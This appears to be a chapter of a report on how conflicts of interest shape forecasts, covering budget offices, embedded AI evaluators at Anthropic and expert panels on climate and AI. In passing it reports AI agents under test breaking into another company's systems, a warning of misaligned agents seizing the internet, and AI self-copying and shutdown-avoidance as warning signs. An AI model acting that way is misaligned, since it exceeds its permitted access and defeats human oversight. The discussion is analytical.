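In the classic experiment on trust in sources, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible, for example, was attributed either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across four topics, students learned the facts equally well whether they trusted or distrusted the source.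 But the net share who moved towards the article's position was more than a fifth when they trusted the source and less than a tenth when they distrusted it.

Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers seemed to remember the argument without connecting it to its source. In a later experiment by Herbert Kelman and Hovland, the difference returned when people were reminded of the source. So an interested party's forecast may gain influence as people repeat it without saying where it came from. The 1951 study can't isolate the effect of a source's interests, though, because Oppenheimer also knew far more about atomic energy than a newspaper's writers did.

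In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion. Their participants read a statement about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, which would have served his own interest. When he argued that they should have more, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor.

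In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, varying the quality of the trial and who had paid for it. They received 269 replies. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but the odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high if a drug company, rather than the National Institutes of Health, had funded the trial. Company funding reduced their willingness about as much for the best trials as for the worst.

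Doctors have some reason to trust company-sponsored trials less, even though this can seem unfair to a company that has run an excellent one. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies, and that the usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. A doctor who looked only at the published methods would therefore miss this difference, although nobody knows whether doctors lower their trust by the right amount.

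People often misjudge how much a conflict of interest biases advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they didn't, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it. Disclosing a forecaster's conflict of interest may therefore leave the public worse off.

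### What happened when governments stopped grading their own budgets

Budget forecasts provide much better evidence than laboratory experiments of how forecasters' interests affect their predictions. A finance minister who predicts faster growth also predicts more tax revenue, and can postpone spending cuts until the revenue falls short. Governments publish these forecasts every year, and economists can soon compare them with the results to measure the bias.

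In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of national income one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. The bias grew with the forecast horizon, which is a reason for caution about relying on interested parties for forecasts of the 2030s.

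The bias was larger in euro countries, which had promised to keep deficits below 3 percent of national income. That difference makes it harder to attribute the average error to bad luck alone, even though the data include the 2008 recession. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that euro governments were especially optimistic when they were already over the limit, and kept forecasting a rapid return to compliance that didn't come. The limit had given them another reason to make their forecasts too optimistic.

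Chile's budget rule depends on the long-run price of copper and the economy's trend rate of growth. A government would like to make both judgments itself, but Chile leaves them to panels of outside experts. When copper prices soared in the 2000s, the panels treated much of the rise as temporary, so the government saved the extra revenue and could spend it during the recession. Frankel found no over-optimism in Chile's official forecasts, even during the boom.

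Many countries have set up independent fiscal councils, which make or check official forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that official forecasts were less biased in euro countries where an independent body produced its own budget forecasts. The councils may not have caused the difference, because a government that wants unbiased forecasts is also more likely to create a council.

The U.S. Congress founded the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that it would no longer depend on the president's numbers. According to the office's own reviews, its economic forecasts have been about as accurate as those of the White House and private forecasters. Its larger contribution is giving both parties estimates that neither controls. In 1994, when Democrats ran Congress and had chosen the office's director, the CBO reported that President Clinton's health plan would add $74 billion to deficits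 by 2000, while the White House had promised savings of $59 billion. Republicans had good reason to trust the CBO's estimate because it hurt the case for a Democratic president's plan even though Democrats had chosen the director.

The Congressional Budget Office has made large errors despite its independence. In January 2001 it projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next ten years, but the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. Much of the difference came from tax cuts and wars that Congress approved later. The projection did not include them because the office has to assume that current law will continue, even when a change is widely expected.

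In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer had the final say over official forecasts until 2010, when the government gave the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). A Treasury review in 2015 concluded that the change had reduced the perception of bias. The OBR's forecasters had no reason to flatter the government, but they were still too optimistic about productivity. Year after year they expected its growth to recover to its old rate, but growth stayed below that rate.

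### Five ways to lose independence

A forecasting body can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Budget offices have been vulnerable in at least five ways:

| What an interested party controls | An example from budget forecasting |
|---|---|
| Funding | Hungary's government stopped paying for the Fiscal Council's staff after the council criticised its plans in 2010 |
| Appointment | The chancellor nominates the OBR's leaders, but a committee of MPs can refuse them |
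| Agenda | British law forbids the OBR to estimate the effects of policies the government has not adopted |
| Staff | The OBR's small team relies on officials in the tax and welfare departments for many detailed estimates |
| Publication | In September 2022 the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without letting the OBR publish a forecast |

The UK's 2022 tax cuts show how much publishing a forecast matters. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had offered to prepare one, but Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng declined. Investors sold British government debt so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene. The missing forecast was only one of their worries, but Parliament thought it serious enough to pass a law in 2024 that lets the OBR publish an assessment of any large tax or spending plan without being asked.

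### Company leaders and people who leave

The people who know most about the next AI systems run the companies that sell them, and they have conflicting interests in how they describe those systems. Saying that the systems will be enormously powerful may attract investors, while saying that they are dangerous may bring regulation that slows the company down or hurts its smaller rivals more than it hurts the company.

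In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might seize much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety fears to promote rules that would shield them from competition and liability. Others could as easily conclude that Amodei was speaking against his company's interest.

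The bridge example shows how this ambiguity weakens a warning. Suppose a listener thinks a leader is equally likely to resemble the repair firm or the toll company. The leader would then warn in 60 percent of dangerous cases and about 30 percent of safe ones, so a warning would raise a 5 percent risk only to about 9 percent. Most of the warnings the listener hears would come from leaders who resemble the repair firm, because those leaders warn far more often.

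Superforecasters have been further off than company leaders about AI's recent progress, so it would be foolish to ignore the leaders. A better response is to give less weight to a leader's warning itself and ask for the evidence behind it.

Some insiders have made their sincerity easier to judge by giving something up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. His refusal seemed likely to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth, but OpenAI backed down after a public outcry and he kept them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading laboratories were racing to build systems they might not be able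 to control.

Economists call an act like this a costly signal, because people who didn't mean what they said would be unlikely to do it. Suppose that 10 points of the repair firm's 60 percent false alarm rate come from honest error and 50 from salesmanship, and that salesmanship also accounts for 10 points of its 90 percent rate of correct warnings. If speaking required such a large sacrifice that only sincere people did it, the rate of correct warnings would fall to 80 percent and the false alarm rate to 10 percent, and the warning would be as strong evidence as the inspector's.

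A personal sacrifice signals sincerity, but it cannot remove the remaining 10 points, because people can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken belief. The people who resign are also likely to be the most alarmed staff, so their views are a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Leaving doesn't make them independent either, because a former employee who becomes known for forecasting disaster has a reputation to protect, just as a well-known sceptic does.

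### Late disclosure and shared beliefs

Most outside forecasts of AI depend on measurements, which also need funding. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, while no earlier model had scored more than 2 percent. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

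Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for openness. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. Both the model and the set of problems differed from those in OpenAI's December test, so the difference in scores doesn't prove cheating.

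AI has since scored above 90 percent on FrontierMath, so the December result did not mislead readers about where the technology was heading. But readers could not have known that at the time, and they treated an independent group's test as a check on OpenAI's claims without knowing that OpenAI had paid for it. Disclosing the funding after the record score probably damaged Epoch's credibility more than disclosing it at the launch would have.

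The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, has supported Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, Metaculus and AI Impacts, and it employed Ajeya Cotra when she made her 2020 forecast. It doesn't earn more if AI arrives sooner, but its leaders have long regarded advanced AI as a serious danger, and people who agree may be more likely to apply for its grants.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that shared beliefs inflate estimates of existential risk from AI. They say that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues reinforce this belief. They add that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so forecasters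 may have been worried about AI before they made their first forecast. A group can be biased in this way even if all its members are honest. A few election results would reveal such a bias among election forecasters, but there are no comparable results for checking forecasts of extinction.

This argument fits the experts in the 2022 tournament better than the superforecasters. The superforecasters belong to the forecasting community, but few of them had ties to effective altruism, and they were much less worried than the experts, far more of whom had such ties. The argument does not justify any particular lower estimate, but it does justify treating agreement among people with the same funders, friends and reading as less than independent confirmation.

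In a small field, even the reviewers have connections to the people they review. Philanthropic donors helped pay for the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, though RAND gives donors no say over its findings. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank Cotra, Kokotajlo and Narayanan for their comments. Models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. RAND disclosed all of this, so readers can at least take it into account.

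### Access in exchange for redaction

An independent observer is of little use without good access to the evidence. Suppose an engineer may inspect the county's bridges only from the riverbank, and warns about 30 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones. The ratio is 1.5, the same as the repair firm's. The engineer has no conflict of interest, but a warning still raises the probability that a bridge is dangerous to only 7 percent.

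Outside forecasters of AI often lack inside information. One of their most important questions is how much AI is already speeding up AI research, because that could make progress accelerate. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies hold the best data on this, such as internal productivity figures, and that much of the public evidence comes from employees with reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

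On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should examine the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

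A company should not be able to veto an evaluator's reports, because selective blocking can give readers far too favourable a picture even if every published word is true. If an evaluator writes 100 reports, 20 of them critical, and the company blocks 15 of the critical ones, the share of critical reports falls from 20 percent of those written to about 6 percent of the 85 published.

Anthropic held such a veto over an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It could also redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing. The reviewers saw only the company's internal Risk Report. OpenAI also removed little from METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's Lucas Sato listed the removals, which included details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and wrote that none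 of them affected the conclusions.

In the first big test of deeper access, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

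Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because other researchers might have interpreted the evidence differently.

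Anthropic removed most of the best evidence when it had no veto, although it removed nothing when it had one. The most likely reason is that deeper access gave METR more secrets to report. If so, the problem will get worse as access improves, unless companies become more willing to publish.

Outsiders cannot easily assess Anthropic's reason for the redactions. A reader who fears a race between AI companies should want to keep methods that speed up research away from competitors. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides what to remove. A neutral reviewer with access to the full evidence could judge each redaction, but the company has not appointed one.

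### What the access revealed

Even with the redactions, the public learned things that Anthropic's own account had played down. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. There it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

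METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the August report could not have made that criticism with much confidence.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. These findings are the nearest thing in AI to the CBO's verdict on the Clinton plan, and they are good evidence that METR does not automatically approve what it reviews. They don't show what would happen if METR decided that a model was too dangerous to release, which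 would harm the company far more.

### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It has other funding, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR's independence is weaker when it comes to its staff and appointment. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

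Evaluators' social ties to the companies are a fair concern, but few people in the field could do this work and have no such ties. The companies' power to withdraw access seems more worrying. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften a finding, as the forecasters with clients did in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, and outsiders would not notice slightly milder wording.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar quoted by 凤凰网, objects that supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, replace its managers or shut it down, while evaluators can only investigate and report. If the company also chooses the evaluators and decides what they see, Hill thinks they resemble an internal compliance department. But Hill concedes that bank supervisors have missed major failures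 and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks, so legal power does not guarantee independence.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet a month before publishing that standard, it named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to fund the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

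Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither is available yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Accenture may do excellent work, but readers would have to trust its reassurances less, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study did with company-funded trials.

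### A forecast built on hidden evidence

Other forecasters were using METR's conclusions within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named METR's assessment as their biggest single source of evidence. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

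The update depended on how much of the acceleration AI had caused. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. One simple way to reach roughly that figure is to raise the overall factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, AI's share of the acceleration, which gives 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4 percent under the most aggressive version of their model.

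This is less secure than it sounds, because the same calculation applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 to 2.4. That is the spread even if the 80 percent is exactly right, and METR called that figure a guess. To narrow the range, an outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic removed. The 2027 forecast therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's interpretation of METR's judgment about data that Anthropic produced and mostly withheld. The project published its reasoning, so critics can check its arithmetic, but they can't check the observations that changed its mind.

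Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, had argued against this kind of dependence in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. This would also let readers tell which evaluators were competent and make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

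Cotra's example is METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Few readers could interpret the November assessment that well.

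## Expert panels, agreement and dissent

Readers who can't interpret the evidence behind a forecast can still ask whether other experts agree with it. Governments do this on a larger scale when they set up panels of scientists. Agreement on a panel can be strong evidence for a forecast, depending on how the members came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose 40 engineers each estimate how many years a dam will last, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20 years. If the errors are independent, those in opposite directions mostly cancel out. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of 20/√40, or about 3 years.

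Now suppose all 40 use the same faulty rainfall record, and this causes a quarter of the variance in their errors. The variance for one engineer is 20², or 400. Of this, 100 comes from the shared fault and stays the same however many engineers there are. Only the other 300 shrinks with averaging, so the variance of the average is

100 + 300/40 = 107.5,

which is a standard deviation of 10.4 years. Four engineers with independent errors would do slightly better, at 10 years. Adding 960 more engineers who use the same record would only reduce the error from 10.4 years to 10.0.

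Nobody could detect the problem from the estimates alone, because a shared fault moves them all in the same direction. Someone who assumed the estimates were independent would calculate an error of only 2.7 years. To judge a panel's agreement, an outsider therefore has to know what its members have in common. Agreement on global warming is impressive partly because thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and shrinking ice all show warming, and a fault in one would not affect the others.

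Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to be more worried. The least worried knew the least about safety research, while the most worried knew slightly less than others about machine learning. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey can't establish how large each camp is. But if experts' estimates of catastrophe follow from one of two starting assumptions, adding ten more experts from one camp to a panel provides little evidence that the camp's assumption is right.

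### How the climate panel works

Two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published studies but does no research of its own, and it produces a set of reports every six or seven years.

Governments first agree on an outline for each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), then they and observer organisations nominate authors. The panel's bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses from the nominees and other experts known for their work. The authors are volunteers, as Climate Access notes. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors from 66 countries, who cited more than 14,000 studies.

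Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments review the second. The IPCC publishes a written reply to every comment on both drafts (IPCC, 2024); the 2021 report received about 78,000 comments. Review editors, who do not write the chapters they oversee, check that the authors have dealt with the comments. If significant scientific disagreements remain, the editors must make sure that an annex describes them (IPCC, 2024).

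Finally, delegates from up to 195 governments meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers. In the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, "approval" means that they have discussed and agreed on every line. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole. Because the delegates work by consensus, a single government can delay a sentence, but the scientists also attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

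Governments use this power to soften the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers weakened the message of the 2023 summary during its week-long approval session.

The approval process also makes the remaining text more credible. In 2021, governments approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. Saudi Arabia's agreement is persuasive because the statement goes against its interests as an oil exporter. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a summary that their own delegates have approved.

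### Defined words for uncertainty

IPCC authors use words with fixed meanings to express how likely an outcome is:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors use a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree on it. They can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in a frightening projection.

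The 2021 report, for example, estimates that if carbon dioxide doubled, the planet would eventually warm by a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. By these definitions, the chance that the answer lies outside the range may be as high as one in three for the first and one in ten for the second. Readers may interpret "likely" and "very likely" differently, but they can look up the definitions.

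### The glacier error

In 2007, the IPCC's report on the impacts of climate change stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but the authors kept the date. Glaciologists' objections forced a correction only after more than two years, and the IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

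The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. That August, the council's committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that the process had been successful overall. But it found that authors did not always respond properly to reviewers' comments, and that some had expressed high confidence in statements that had little evidence. The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors.

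The reviewers recommended giving review editors more authority and using numerical probabilities only where the evidence was good enough. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and new guidance on uncertainty, and in November 2011 it revised its procedures for writing, reviewing and approving reports (IPCC, 2011).

The false date appeared in one regional chapter and not in the summary that governments approved, so it gives little reason to doubt the panel's main conclusions. But it shows that thousands of reviewers can fail to stop a mistake if nobody has to act on their objections.

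### What consensus can leave out

The 2007 reports also projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought scientists did not yet understand it well enough. The summary disclosed the omission, but a hurried reader could easily have mistaken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

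In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that authors who are trying to agree tend to concentrate on the expected outcome and neglect extreme possibilities, which may matter more to policymakers. The 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dealt with this problem better. It gives a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions are very high, and adds that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out.

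When a panel forecasts the risk of a catastrophe, its joint statement can hide extreme estimates. Suppose 36 of its 40 members put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and four put it at 30 percent. Almost all of them would accept a statement that the chance is "about 1 percent", but an official who trusts all the members equally should use the average, 3.9 percent. If the panel publishes the individual estimates, the official can calculate that average and ask the four what they know that the others don't.

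### Two international assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. He has ultimate responsibility for the text, according to the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) from DSIT, the British government's science and technology department. Governments do not approve the report line by line. The first full edition, DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had 100 expert contributors, including nominees from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

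In the 2025 edition, Bengio et al. openly reported that experts disagreed about the chance of losing control of AI within several years. Some thought it implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a modest risk that deserved attention because losing control would be so serious. Officials cannot use this range of views in a calculation, but they at least know that the experts are divided.

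The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer, and none may work for the UN.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and raised a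 possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

Governments have much less control over this panel than over the IPCC. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some influence over how the panel works, but richer countries refused. The governments could not agree on detailed rules either, so the panel has to write its own. This lets it work quickly and without line-by-line negotiation. But no government has committed itself to the findings, and the country with the most important AI companies voted against appointing the members.

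The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online before releasing its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or other support.

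The report covers health, jobs, human rights and languages as well as catastrophic risks. The panel concludes that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may not have it until it is too late.

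The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability and does not use defined terms like the IPCC's. Members could accept that sentence whether they think the chance is 1 percent or 50 percent, so an official learns very little from their agreement on it.

Two international groups have reached similar conclusions, but their agreement gives officials less reason for confidence than if the groups had worked separately. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims.

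### The case against the UN panel

A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown itself to be independent (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but objected that readers had to take its independence on trust.

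Their first complaint is about conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but the founding resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and the report does not include them. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests, while IPCC authors disclose theirs confidentially to a committee. There is a good case for making AI experts' interests public, because companies employ so many of the leading experts. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

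Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of playing down disagreement. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but it presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers can't tell which points were disputed or by how many members. The panel usefully lists subjects, such as AI's effects on jobs, where the evidence is too weak for confident conclusions. But a lack of evidence is different from a dispute between experts who have seen the same evidence.

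Their third objection is that the panel warns against relying on safety tests that companies design for themselves, but then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is only partly fair, because the report takes some of its benchmark scores from Epoch AI and its figures on the length of tasks AI can complete from METR, and neither organisation builds AI models. But the panel does not mention that OpenAI paid for one of those benchmarks, FrontierMath. The panel could have answered much of the criticism by adding a sentence on who funded each main source.

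Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods for choosing topics and settling disagreements, the competing views where members differ, and every member's interests. They also want a committee that can exclude members from discussions in which they have a stake. They would pool donations so that no government's money supports a particular report. They would also separate the scientific work from the secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. The two are already partly separate, since the staff who help draft the reports answer to the panel on content.

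The critics disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the consensus itself. It argues that the definition of AI that the 40 experts agreed on leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this wording, though meant to be neutral, makes it easier to overlook who is responsible for harm.

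The panel does not seem to have answered Tucker and colleagues directly. On 21 September it released a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), repeated that the panel's findings do not need the UN's approval, which is relevant to its independence from the UN but not to its members' interests. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, following an investigation into the panel's links to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. If the panel had published its members' interests in July, readers would have learned about them from the panel instead of from a newspaper.

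### Twenty percent against 0.12 percent

Most panels look for statements that all their members can sign. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI, 11 of them worried and 11 sceptical, and asked them to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result of the participants' eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls.

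The worried participants were all specialists suggested by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

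Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. Both also expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group noted that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be dangerous to people too.

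Participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best question for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted a demonstration. The worried group would become less worried if years of progress produced no such finding.

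Even this question would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. An example from Rosenberg and colleagues of a fairly informative question helps explain why. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent sees a one-in-five chance that some warning sign will appear. If it does, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, to about 3.4 percent, but is still far from 20 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent.

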